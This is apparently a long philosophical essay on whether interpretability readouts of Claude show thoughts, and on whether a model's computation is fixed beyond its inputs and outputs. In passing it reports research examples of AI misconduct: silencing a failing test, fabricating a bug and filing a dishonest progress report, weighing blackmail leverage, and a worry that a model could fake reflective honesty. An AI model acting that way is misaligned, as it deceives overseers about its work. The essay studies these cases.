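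Coherence isn't enough, since what is true in a novel is usually coherent too. A model writing a story about a forged will has to treat the will as fake within the story without believing that any real will is fake. Gurnee and colleagues found a possible sign that Claude keeps track of this difference. When they told it to play one of 40 characters, such as a cynic or a poet, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high in the readout at the start of its reply. The words didn't rank high when Claude answered as itself, or in the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. But nothing in the readout connects "fictional" to a particular claim, and the word could also mean that fiction is the topic.

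An experiment on preferences comes closer to showing an attitude. Gurnee and colleagues first had Claude choose between outcomes where there is no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or lower food costs. They then started its reply with the option it had rejected. Right after those words, "BUT" appeared much more strongly in the readout than when the reply started with Claude's preferred option or with a factual error. Yet Claude still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases.

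Gurnee and colleagues call "BUT" an objection that Claude doesn't voice, and the comparison with the preferred option supports them. Judged by its use, it would be an odd objection, because it rarely changed which side Claude argued for. Claude might instead have been preparing to concede a drawback, which is more natural after an unattractive option. Researchers could ablate "BUT" and see whether the rest of the argument contains fewer qualifications.

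Not every thought is a belief. Someone who wonders whether a letter is fake is thinking, so "fake" could belong to a thought even if it met none of the four standards. But an auditor who wants to explain why Claude left out the search results needs to know whether Claude had concluded that they were fake or had only considered the possibility.

### Availability as the whole of the matter

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop global workspace theory, don't require a thought to have structure or involve a particular attitude. For them, being conscious of something just means that the information is broadcast in the brain. They write that the J-space contains covert thoughts because Claude can name its contents, bring them up on instruction and use them in different tasks, and because it loses much of its flexible reasoning without them. If a person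 could do all this with the idea that a letter is fake, it would be strange to deny that the person had thought it.

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed new tests, one of which has produced early results. According to their theory, an animal can learn to connect two events without consciousness if they overlap in time, but needs consciousness if there is a gap between them. To test this in Claude, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey suggested sequences in which the first word, such as "violin", determines the last, such as "river", with a varying number of other words in between. Dehaene and Naccache report that ablating the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word after longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent. This fits their theory, but longer gaps may also make the task harder, and the ablation might harm any harder task more. A fair comparison would need an equally hard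 task without a gap.

They do care about structure, because they believe human thought depends on symbols and rules for combining them. They are intrigued that J-space activations are "spiky", meaning that most directions are nearly inactive while a few are very active. We should expect this pattern from a system of symbols, since each symbol is either present or absent, but also from a list of unrelated words, so the spikes are not evidence of rules for combining symbols.

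Butlin and colleagues divide the claim about a global workspace into stronger and weaker versions. The weakest is that a model has a privileged set of representations, available for report and flexible reasoning. A stronger version is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what effects its contents have. The strongest is that the model has a full workspace like the one the theory describes in the brain, which also connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them. Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the privileged set and some signs of a stream. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the rest of Claude's processing consists of separate modules.

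Whether the readout's contents can be called thoughts depends partly on whether they form a stream or only a set. In a set, some representations might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, with little influence between them. In a stream, as in a train of thought, the representations already present affect which ones come next. In the arithmetic experiment, 21 leads to 42 and then to 49, but this shows influence only within one calculation. Butlin and colleagues also warn against inferring a stream from J-lens vectors' effects on many parts of the network. The lens selects directions with large effects on output, so we should expect them to have large effects inside the network too, even if each works in its own way.

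We can find out whether Claude uses a representation of "fake" in its reasoning without settling whether it has subjective experiences. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, action and report, from phenomenal consciousness, what it is like to be in a certain state. Experiments with the J-lens bear directly only on access. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of experience to disappear once we understand access in enough detail. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain, because experience might also require something that language models lack, such as living cells.

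### Variables, or words waiting for their turn

Nanda describes the J-space more modestly, as an approximation of a working memory where the model keeps intermediate variables. A program that looks up a number of legs might store "spider" in a variable called "animal" and pass it to the next step. The surrounding code provides the structure, so the program can use the value without having any attitude towards spiders. Nanda also gives a reason to expect such a memory. Many parts of a network can produce or use the concept "basketball", so it is efficient for them to share one direction, just as well-organised code uses standard interfaces. This account explains the swap experiments with fewer assumptions than a theory of consciousness does. Nanda doesn't find this disappointing, because reading such a memory is roughly what Nanda imagines reading an AI's mind would involve.

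The lens may also be showing mainly words the model may soon say. This interpretation closely follows how researchers compute the lens, and it fits some readouts very well. In nine prompts, a user mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "sorry" and "loss" at or near the top of the readout while Claude was still reading the message. Claude's reply then expressed sympathy. We could call the readout a sympathetic thought, but it could just as well show a reply that Claude has started to prepare.

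The commentator antra, whom thezvi quotes, calls everything the lens shows "narrative-in-waiting". On this view, the words belong to the text the model is producing, as a character's thoughts belong to a novel. The novelist's reasons for writing a scene as they did needn't appear in it. Similarly, whatever leads a model to write in a certain voice, or with more or less engagement, may never reach the top of the list. If antra is right, the readout is closer to the thoughts of the character called Claude than to those of the system that writes the character.

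### Does the workspace follow from the method?

The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel objects that Gurnee and colleagues have built their conclusion into their method. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, Hoel describes the J-lens as a measure of reportability, averaged over contexts. If researchers select representations for being reportable, then define a workspace by features that naturally go with reportability, they should find one in almost any capable model. Hoel also offers less remarkable explanations for several results. Broadcasting might only mean that later layers are more likely to use easily reported information, and the sharp switch between two countries might only mean that the model settles on one reading of an ambiguous prompt. The logit lens, which Hoel considers an even more direct measure of reportability,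 shows much of the same structure.

This is a serious problem for using the results to test a theory of consciousness. Researchers usually infer what a person is conscious of from what the person reports. If a theory then defines consciousness as the availability of information for report, its predictions and the evidence for them have the same source, so they can never disagree. Hoel calls this strict dependency. One of Hoel's examples is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that global accessibility is consciousness, rather than a cause of it.

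The objection has less force against the claim that Claude reasons with these representations. The method guarantees that the vector for "63" tends to promote the word "63", but not that Claude will carry out the rest of the calculation correctly when 63 replaces an intermediate result. The claim also fails in some cases, so it isn't trivially true. Swapping number words failed where swapping countries worked, although a model can report "seven" as easily as "France". Hoel could reply that the vectors for those number words were only weakly present, so the test provides little evidence about reportable contents. But then the difference in how Claude handles countries and small numbers is a discovery about Claude.

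Hoel's objection to the boundaries of the workspace is stronger. Gurnee and colleagues exclude the last few layers, where the readout mostly matches the next word, and they admit that they chose this cutoff partly after seeing the data. If they had included those layers, the workspace would contain the representations that are most obviously words the model is about to say. Hoel also argues that some open models behave much like Claude even though their layers are not as sharply divided, which raises a wider question about how much a model's behaviour can show about its computation.

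### Thoughts that earn their place by predicting

On Dennett's best-known account of belief, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We can often predict a chess program's move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without knowing how it calculates. Nothing inside the program has to resemble the sentence "I want to win". Chalmers places this account in a tradition of interpreting people through their behaviour, which has gradually lost ground to approaches that also use facts about what happens inside them.

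For Dennett, a word in a readout could help us decide which thoughts to attribute to the model, but it would be neither a thought nor necessary for one. If Claude believes that the search results are fake, we would expect it to leave them out, and perhaps also to warn the user and distrust the next result from the same source. Someone who predicts this behavior correctly has good grounds for attributing the belief. Attributing different attitudes also leads to different predictions. In the blackmail scenario, anyone who took "leverage" as an intention to blackmail would have made wrong predictions, while someone who took it as a passing consideration would not.

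On this account, the lens can be tested directly. One group of people would predict Claude's next actions from a transcript, and another would also see the readouts. If the readouts didn't improve the predictions, Dennett would have no reason to treat them as a guide to Claude's thoughts. The test on silently followed hints was of this kind, and the lens did only slightly better than a count of the words in the prompt.

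Most of the J-space experiments are consistent with several of these positions. The table gives a prediction that follows from each position and a result that would count against that position.

| If the J-space contains | We should expect that | This would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Globally available thoughts | Holding one idea makes it harder to hold another | The model can hold many unrelated ideas at no cost |
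| A unified stream | Its contents affect what enters next, even on another subject | Different kinds of content have separate mechanisms |
| Working variables | Later steps use its contents | Clear contents appear that no step uses |
| Words soon to be said | A word fades when the model will have no occasion to say it | The word remains anyway |
| Whatever is reportable, and nothing more | All easily reported contents also take part in reasoning | Reasoning bypasses some easily reported contents |
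| Clues to beliefs, in Dennett's sense | Readouts improve predictions of behaviour | The text alone allows equally good predictions |

### Citrus fruits and a crooked painting

When Claude had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", "orange" ranked first in the readout in the middle of "crookedly". In some layers, the readout included words for the mental task, such as "thinking", "imagine" and "focused". In the last layers, it changed to "edly", the rest of the word Claude was writing.

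Nanda was surprised that this worked and has no good explanation of the mechanism. Copying the sentence doesn't require any fruit, so "orange" isn't an obvious intermediate result. The result also fits poorly with the idea that the lens shows words the model is about to say, since the prompt had already fixed the rest of the sentence. But the lens includes effects on later words, and someone who has just asked for thoughts about citrus fruits may well ask about them next. Dehaene and Naccache's theory fits more directly, because people can deliberately hold an idea in mind while doing something else. Claude also reportedly gets moderately worse at arithmetic when it has to hold a concept in mind, as expected if the space for such concepts is limited. But an extra instruction might distract the model in other ways.

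Gurnee and colleagues also told Claude to ignore a concept. The concept then appeared in the readout less often than when they told Claude to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. People have similar trouble when told not to think of a white bear. The mention alone can explain why the concept appeared, but not why the two instructions had different effects. Deliberate control would explain the difference, but so would preparation for later words, because a topic that the user wants Claude to ignore is less likely to come up again.

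In another version, Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. "Nine" appeared in the readout, followed by "seven" in later layers. Neither number was in the prompt, so the prompt's wording alone can't explain them. If Claude was only preparing for a possible question, "seven" would be useful, but "nine" is useful mainly as a step toward "seven". This supports Nanda's comparison with variables. The readout also contained "answer" and "equals", but a reader without the prompt couldn't tell which number was the answer to what.

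A user of Neuronpedia's demo tried a harder version on a Qwen model, asking it to copy a sentence while concentrating first on ocean creatures and then on land animals. The readouts shifted from ocean creatures to land animals at roughly the right point, with some overlap. This shift would not be expected if the words had appeared only because the prompt mentioned both groups, but the trial was informal and had no controls.

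The most suggestive result came when Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about one of 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The concept nearly always appeared in the readout anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. None of these words appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

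Dehaene and Naccache see this as a form of self-monitoring, which they say a conscious machine needs in addition to global availability. If they are right, "damn" belongs to a thought with both structure and attitude, in which Claude recognises that it has failed and reacts badly. Antra instead treats "damn" as part of the story, a reaction the assistant character could have voiced. Gurnee and colleagues concede that the instruction itself might produce the word, whether or not Claude fails. Researchers could test this with an instruction that Claude can follow only some of the time. If "damn" appeared as often when Claude succeeded as when it failed, it wouldn't be a reaction to failing.

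### Training what a model would say

Counterfactual reflection training tests whether Claude reasons with representations of things it might say. If it does, changing what it would say in a situation should also change how it reasons there, even if nobody asks it to say anything. To test this on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took 10,000 tasks, stopped each one at a random point, and added a question, such as whether there were principles the model should be thinking about.

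To produce the training answers, the researchers gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and had it apply the relevant ones to the task. They then removed the principles from the text and trained the model to produce only the answers. In one example, the model had silenced a failing software test by replacing a function with a line that only returned "false", and in its reflection it called this deceptive.

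The trained model also behaved better when nobody asked it to reflect. One test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and then created one by editing the code. The researchers put the model in the agent's place and asked for a short progress report. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after. Training also made words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" more common in the readout before the report began. When the researchers ablated the J-lens vectors of 176 such words, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. The ablation therefore removed most of the improvement on this test, but a similar ablation left most of the improvement in place on the test with a hidden order to deceive.

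Gurnee and colleagues think the experiment supports their view that a model reports from and silently reasons with the same representations. But a progress report resembles the text that the training changed, because the model has to describe its own conduct. Most of the improvement came from open admissions, which replaced reports that made the fabrication clear only to a careful reader. The ablation may have made such admissions harder to write, since they use many of the same words. The original model would lose less because it made fewer open admissions. The results therefore also fit the idea that the J-space contains mainly words the model is ready to output.

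Nanda likes the experiment but doesn't consider it much evidence for the paper's main claims, because many theories of how language models work could have suggested it. Training on thoughtful text about honesty might make a model more honest in general. To test this, researchers could train a second model on the same reflections as separate essays, without the tasks they refer to. The second model should improve less than the first if the training works by changing what comes to mind in particular situations, and about as much if it makes models more honest in general.

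If training became intensive enough, thezvi worries, a model would learn to write the right reflections without thinking them, or without letting them affect what it does. If the J-lens shows words the model is ready to say, it might still show "honest" in the middle of a task, because the model would be ready to say the word if someone interrupted. But on Dehaene and Naccache's account, "honest" would hardly count as a thought about the task unless the model also used it for something other than writing reflections.

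## Is there a fact about what a model computes beyond its inputs and outputs?

Asking whether Claude used "honest" or "spider" in its reasoning assumes there is a fact about which steps it took. A sceptic can deny this in a stronger or weaker form.

### Two forms of scepticism

The strong sceptical thesis is that two systems compute the same thing if they give the same output for every possible input, and that any description of inner steps is an observer's interpretation. The condition covers every possible input because systems that have given the same outputs so far could still differ on the next input.

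The thesis is obviously true of functions in the mathematical sense. A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, so two systems with the same pairing compute the same function. But many procedures can usually compute the same function. Bubble sort orders a list by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items, while merge sort splits the list, sorts the parts and combines them. The strong thesis is controversial because it denies that there is a fact about which procedure a system follows.

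According to the weak sceptical thesis, there are facts about inner causes, such as which numbers in a network depend on which others, but these facts don't fix a single description of the computation. If the thesis is true, experiments can rule out some accounts of how Claude gets from webs to eight legs, but several incompatible accounts could fit the results of every experiment, and none of them would be the only correct one.

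Both theses go further than saying that a model's procedure is hard to discover. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) argues that inputs and outputs provide too little evidence about mechanisms, because a model might pass a test by memorizing patterns where a person would have to reason, and concludes that researchers should look inside the model. A strong sceptic would reply that there is no fact beyond the inputs and outputs to find there.

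Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the opposite view. They hold that a trained network contains an explanation of its behaviour, made up of its learned representations and the operations on them. A researcher's explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's too. If the strong thesis were true, explanatory faithfulness would add nothing to behavioural faithfulness.

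### Two ways to answer questions about animals

Two hypothetical systems answer questions about the legs and antennae of two animals. The first uses a clue, either "spins webs" or "lives in an anthill", to identify the animal, then looks up the requested fact about it. The second is a table that stores an answer for each of the four possible prompts. The two systems always give the same answers.

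Suppose we replace "spider" with "ant" halfway through the two-step system's work. The table has no intermediate step, so the nearest equivalent is to replace the 8 it stores for webs and legs with a 6.

| Prompt | Both systems before the change | Two-step system after the change | Table after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs of the animal that spins webs | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Antennae of the animal that spins webs | 0 | 2 | 0 |
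| Legs of the animal that lives in an anthill | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Antennae of the animal that lives in an anthill | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A single change to the two-step system changes both answers about the animal that spins webs to the right answers for an ant, while a change to the table alters only one entry. We could write "spider" beside the table's entries about webs, but replacing it with "ant" would have no effect because the word isn't used to look up answers.

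Millière and Buckner apply the interventionist account of causation to language models. On this account, one thing directly causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. By this standard, the word "spider" is a cause of the answer in the two-step system but not in the table, and this difference doesn't depend on the observer.

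The systems would also differ in how much they must store and be taught. With 100 clues about 20 animals and ten questions about each animal, the table needs 1,000 answers, while the two-step system needs only 100 links from clues to animals and 200 facts about animals. If we added one link from a new clue to a familiar animal, the two-step system could answer all ten questions from that clue, but the table would need ten new entries. So two systems that give the same answers now could give different answers after the same lesson.

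A strong sceptic might say that an intervention is just another kind of input, but then the two systems don't have the same mapping from inputs to outputs. If a change to any internal number counts as an input, two systems are equivalent only when they have the same inner causal structure, and the strong thesis becomes a claim its opponents accept. Alternatively, the sceptic might admit that the systems differ causally but deny that they compute differently. The dispute is then largely about the word "compute", and an auditor would still want to know whether one internal state affects many answers.

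### Block's lookup table

The best-known argument against the strong thesis uses a table that can hold a conversation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block asks whether a system must be intelligent if it can respond sensibly to anything anyone might type. He considers the finitely many series of sentences that people could type within an hour. He then imagines a large team of programmers recording every series that reads as a conversation in which one side always responds sensibly.

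When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. If the programmers wrote the responses they imagined Block's Aunt Bertha would give, the machine would chat like her for an hour, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

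Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. Martians who processed information very differently from humans could still be intelligent, and Block argues only that searching a list of ready-made replies isn't enough. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would be intelligent in its own right, but the list-searching machine displays only the intelligence of its programmers, one of whom must have thought of any good pun it makes.

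One objection is that this changes the meaning of "intelligent". Block replies with the case of a person who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. We would think this person was a genius until we found out about the method, so ordinary judgements of intelligence already depend on more than performance. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the machine example doesn't hold behaviour fixed while intelligence varies.

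The example is more convincing about computation than about intelligence. Suppose the judge asks for 17 times 23. The machine finds a recorded conversation that contains the question and types "391". The programmers did the multiplication long ago, and the machine only searches for their answer. We can accept this without deciding what intelligence is.

A real language model can't be such a table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{20}=10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers can't store that many separate answers, so it must use the same internal machinery for many prompts. But we can't infer from its size and the range of its abilities which steps it reuses, or that it uses any steps for a particular question. It may well have memorized the number of legs on a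 spider, or even the answer to a common question about the animal that spins webs.

### The rock and the wall

Another argument for the strong thesis starts from the worry that inner steps are too easy to find. On a simple philosophical account, a physical system implements a computation, or carries it out, if we can map the system's physical states to the computation's states so that the physical states follow one another in the right order.

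The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* illustrates the problem with a rock that warms up in the morning sun. Its temperature rises from $T$ to $T+1$, $T+2$ and $T+3$. If we label the first and third temperatures 0 and the others 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, so it seems to implement a device that alternates between two states.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam generalized this idea in *Representation and Reality* (1988). According to Putnam, no ordinary object is ever in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from outside keep changing it. We can therefore divide any stretch of an object's history into successive states and label them however we like. Putnam concluded that every such object implements every finite automaton that takes no inputs. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited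 number of states and rules for moving between them. The philosopher John Searle similarly argued that, under the right interpretation, a wall could be running the word processor WordStar.

A system with inputs and outputs must at least give the right responses, which a rock doesn't do. But Putnam argued that any system that gives the right responses implements every automaton that gives the same ones, because we can still label the states in between however we like. If so, the table of answers also implements the two-step procedure, and there is no further fact about which one it follows. Putnam saw this as a problem for functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of having the right internal organization, because functionalism "would imply behaviorism".

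### Why a mapping must cover what didn't happen

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that a real implementation must also behave as the automaton would in states and with inputs that didn't occur. If a device switches from state 0 to state 1, then anything that puts it in state 0 should lead to state 1. The rock fails this test because, at temperature $T$ in the evening, it would cool down instead of entering state 1. Putnam's labels describe only one run of an automaton, not the other runs it could have had.

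According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson and Piccinini identified a different fault in 2024. They require each physical state to carry exactly as much information about what the computation will do as the computational state it stands for. The rock's temperature carries too much, because a reading of $T+2$ shows that this is the second 0 in the sequence, while the state 0 alone doesn't.

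Chalmers finds that the requirement about unrealized states is not enough. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime but also prints 0 either way. If the simple machine keeps a record of all its inputs, each series of inputs puts it in a different state, and we can label that state with the one the prime-tester would have reached after the same inputs. This labelling is correct for every series of inputs, including those that never occur. The simple machine also needs a dial with many positions, to provide states for any that the prime-tester couldn't reach from its starting point. By this standard, a machine that only prints zeros and keeps a record is testing numbers for primality.

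A transformer's activations keep a record of the prompt, so different prompts produce different total states. If researchers could label each total state as a whole, they could attribute to the model almost any procedure that gives the same outputs.

Chalmers therefore requires a computation's states to have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate physical region, and the system must respond correctly when we vary the parts independently and recombine them. In the two-step system, one part might hold the animal and another the question. The system must give the right result for every combination, even when the clue was about webs but we set the animal to "ant" and the question to one about legs.

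Even this condition allows some false implementations, but only enormous ones. A system without the relevant structure could get every combination right only if each part kept a record of all the other parts. A system with three parts would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about $5\times10^{47}$ times as large. Chalmers concedes that the definition needs another condition to exclude such systems. He also accepts that most systems implement more than one automaton, and that we can choose which to talk about. But whether a system implements a given complex automaton is an objective fact, and very few systems do.

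Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects the appeal to what would have happened. The objection has some force when the subject is consciousness. Chalmers discusses a related argument by Tim Maudlin, who asks whether blocking an idle connection could really change what a system experiences. It seems odd that it could, but much less odd that idle parts should matter to which procedure a system follows. The claim that Claude looked up the number of legs of whatever animal it had identified is partly a claim about what it would have answered if it had identified a different one.

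### A network is easier to test than a rock

Chalmers's demand is hard to test on a brain, because neuroscientists can't restore it to an earlier state and change just one thing. Researchers can do both with a language model. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, point out that only time and computing power limit what researchers can observe and change. At least one description of the network, as a long series of arithmetic operations, passes every such test. Millière and Buckner add that this description alone doesn't explain the network's behaviour, so we still need to know whether a more useful description also holds.

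The experiments on J-lens vectors also avoid labels that fit only after the fact. In the arithmetic experiment, for example, the supposed steps implied a particular answer for each swap of an intermediate result, and Claude gave that answer. We can't use Putnam's labels to predict what the rock will do, because we can choose them only once we know what it did.

But a network doesn't fit Chalmers's definition exactly. The definition gives each part of a computation its own physical region, while the directions for "spider" and "ant" overlap and are spread over the same neurons. Chalmers suggests that a weaker form of independence might be enough. Geiger and colleagues develop one such proposal, called causal abstraction, in which a part can be a direction instead of a group of neurons. However, if researchers may use any mapping they like, the claim that a network implements a particular computation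 becomes trivial again.

The match with a simple procedure is also imperfect, since a sizeable minority of swaps on two-hop prompts failed to produce the expected answer. We could say that the model follows the two-step procedure only on some prompts, or that it follows a more complicated one on all of them. This may help the weak sceptic but not the strong one, because a rock or a table of answers would fail nearly all such tests.

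### Mechanisms and labels

Gualtiero Piccinini would reject both the strong thesis and the idea that a mapping is enough for computation. In *Computing Mechanisms*, he defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to generate output strings from input strings, and possibly internal states, according to a general rule that applies to all the relevant strings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mechanism in this sense as a system of organized parts, each with functions to perform, like the organs of the digestive system. A rock has no such parts, so it doesn't compute. *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015), which sets out this account, objects that even sophisticated mapping theories make everything a computer.

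Piccinini's account also allows for mistakes. If a calculator breaks and prints 5 for 2 + 2, a mapping theorist can say only that it computed some other function, but a mechanist can say that it failed to compute the sum. Similarly, if the first part of the two-step system produced "ant" for the animal that spins webs, that part would have malfunctioned.

It is less clear how this account applies to Claude. The table of answers is a computing mechanism too, so the account distinguishes it from the two-step system only by their parts. A calculator's parts get their functions from its designers, but nobody designed a part of Claude to identify animals. A mechanist would have to argue that training gave a part of Claude that function, much as Dretske argues that learning can give functions to the states of an animal's brain. Evidence that this part developed because it improved predictions about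 animals would support the argument.

Piccinini doesn't require a computation to represent anything. The philosopher Frances Egan takes a middle position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. She holds that a computation has mathematical content, meaning that its states stand for numbers or other mathematical objects and its operations stand for mathematical functions. She treats any content about the world as a gloss that helps us predict and explain.

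Egan would therefore agree with the sceptic about the word "spider" but not about the steps. It could be a fact that some layers turn one list of numbers into another, and that later layers turn this second list into a high score for "8". Calling the second list "spider" would be a gloss, a useful way to connect the calculation with the question we asked. If an identical network existed on a planet where "spider" named some other eight-legged, web-spinning creature, it would perform the same computation, but the best gloss would be different.

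On this view, an auditor who sees "manipulation" in a readout should ask whether the label helps predict what the model will do in other situations. Egan's position fits well with the limits of J-lens labels, which describe an effect on output rather than a meaning. But the gloss is still needed, because we couldn't tell from the mathematics alone whether an answer of 6 was a mistake about spiders.

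### One gate, two computations

Oron Shagrir agrees that a theory of implementation can avoid Putnam's result, but argues that the causal facts may still leave open which computation a system performs. *The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir 2022) describes an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. The output is high (7–10 volts) if both inputs are high, low (0–3 volts) if both are low, and medium (4–6 volts) otherwise.

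To treat the gate as a logical device, we have to decide which voltages count as 1 and which as 0. If only a high voltage counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If a medium voltage also counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Only high counts as 1 | High and medium count as 1 |
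|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, medium | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| High, low | Medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Medium, medium | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Medium, low | Medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Shagrir's example is much harder to dismiss than Putnam's rock, because both readings of the gate use the same physical property in the same simple way and hold for every input the gate could receive. No change to the voltages would produce a result that fits one reading but not the other. Shagrir isn't claiming that the gate computes everything, since its physical behaviour determines which function it computes once we fix how voltages correspond to 0 and 1.

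The ambiguity also affects larger systems. From this gate and a similar one, Shagrir builds a device that adds two one-digit binary numbers. If medium voltages count as 1, the same device is a pair of OR gates. Shagrir argues that when we use it for addition, we classify it with other adding machines and ignore the OR gates. If we used it for another task, the OR gates might become the relevant description. Something must therefore select one of the computations the device implements. Shagrir thinks that what the device's states represent at least partly determines which computation takes place, whereas Egan thinks it only helps us describe the computation.

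Piccinini and others have challenged this argument. One reply is that the gate performs a single computation with three values, and that AND and OR are two ways of leaving out detail. Another is that the surrounding system can determine whether the gate computes AND or OR, with no appeal to meaning. Suppose the gate connects two smoke detectors to a siren, whose threshold determines which differences in voltage matter. If the siren sounds at 4 volts or more, the gate sets it off when either detector's voltage is at least medium. If the siren needs 7 volts, both detectors have to send a high voltage.

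In a language model, the right label for a direction could depend on how later layers use it. Suppose a direction is strongly active for spiders, moderately active for scorpions and inactive for insects. We might label it "spider" if only strong activity counts, or "arachnid" if moderate activity counts too. "Arachnid" fits a later step that produces "eight" as the number of legs in both cases, while "spider" fits a step that produces "spins webs" only when the activity is strong. The model might contain both steps, in which case each label would be right for one of them.

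Shagrir's gate is the best support for the weak thesis, because it is a real device whose causal facts are all known, and two descriptions still fit it. It doesn't support the strong thesis, because the two descriptions differ in how they group the voltages, and neither could turn the gate into a table of stored answers. An auditor could therefore be right that a state changes what a model does even if there is no single correct way to divide that state into categories.

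### Hoel's substitution argument

Systems with the same outputs but different inner workings also appear in an argument about consciousness, in Hoel's *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025). In Hoel's account, scientists test a theory of consciousness by comparing what it predicts a system experiences, based on the system's inner workings, with what they infer from the system's reports and other behaviour. If the system is replaced with one that behaves identically but works differently inside, the inference stays the same. A theory whose prediction changes no longer matches that inference, and Hoel concludes that such a theory is false.

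If no such replacement changes the prediction, the theory depends only on behaviour. Hoel calls theories with this strict dependency trivial, and also finds the dependency in Anthropic's work on the J-space.

Hoel applies this dilemma to language models through a chain of replacements. A wide enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any such model's outputs as closely as we like, and a lookup table can replace that network. Hoel argues that only a trivial theory could imply that the table is conscious. If a theory implies that the language model is conscious but the table isn't, its conclusion depends on something that can vary while the behaviour stays the same, so the replacement falsifies the theory. Hoel thinks the argument may not apply to humans because they keep learning, while the language models Hoel considers don't change once in use.

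A defender of such a theory could reply, using Block's chess player, that once we know a system's reports come from a list, we have good reason to stop treating them as evidence of experience. The inference from behaviour would then change along with the theory's prediction, so the two would still match. Hoel answers that we would need a reason, independent of the theory being tested, to trust the language model's reports more than the table's.

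In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, Hoel treats open models with less sharply divided layers as substitutes of this kind for Claude. The comparison is looser than the formal argument requires, because these models and Claude answer many prompts differently. The difference in structure might therefore go with a difference in ability.

Another critic replies that Hoel's standard would rule out ordinary scientific identities. If water is H₂O, no experiment can make them behave differently, but the claim that they are identical is still scientific because it would have been false if H₂O had lacked the properties people already used to recognize water. A theory that identifies consciousness with the availability of information could likewise fail if available information turned out to lack the features we associate with consciousness.

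The reply shows that an identity isn't trivial just because neither side can exist without the other. But chemists could examine water in two independent ways. They could identify it by its taste and boiling point, and they could find out what it is made of by splitting it into hydrogen and oxygen. Hoel objects that theories of consciousness often have only one way to examine experience, through the subject's reports. To answer this objection, a theory would need evidence of experience that doesn't come entirely from reports and similar behaviour.

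Hoel's argument is about theories of consciousness, and it depends on the strong sceptical thesis being false, because replacing one algorithm with another would change nothing if there were no fact about which one a system runs. We can also test claims about computation with evidence that Hoel's argument doesn't hold fixed, such as a system's internal states. If we replaced Claude with a lookup table that gave the same answers, an experimenter who looked inside would find no "spider" state to exchange for "ant".

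## Can experiments single out one description of the computation?

The weak sceptical thesis holds that several incompatible descriptions could fit every experiment. To test it, researchers need an exact standard for when a network carries out a given algorithm. They can then check how many algorithms meet that standard. Much recent work uses causal abstraction as the standard.

### Interventions that agree

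A simple algorithm may explain a network's behaviour better than a full list of its calculations, but it could also fit that behaviour while having no connection to the network's inner workings. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) count an algorithm as a faithful simplification if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the matching changes in the network.

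*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the common example of adding three numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$. One algorithm first computes the intermediate variable $S=x+y$ and then adds $z$. Suppose a network's middle layer holds the activation $h=(x+y,\;z)$ and its output is the sum of these two numbers. The map from activations to the variable takes the first number as the value of $S$.

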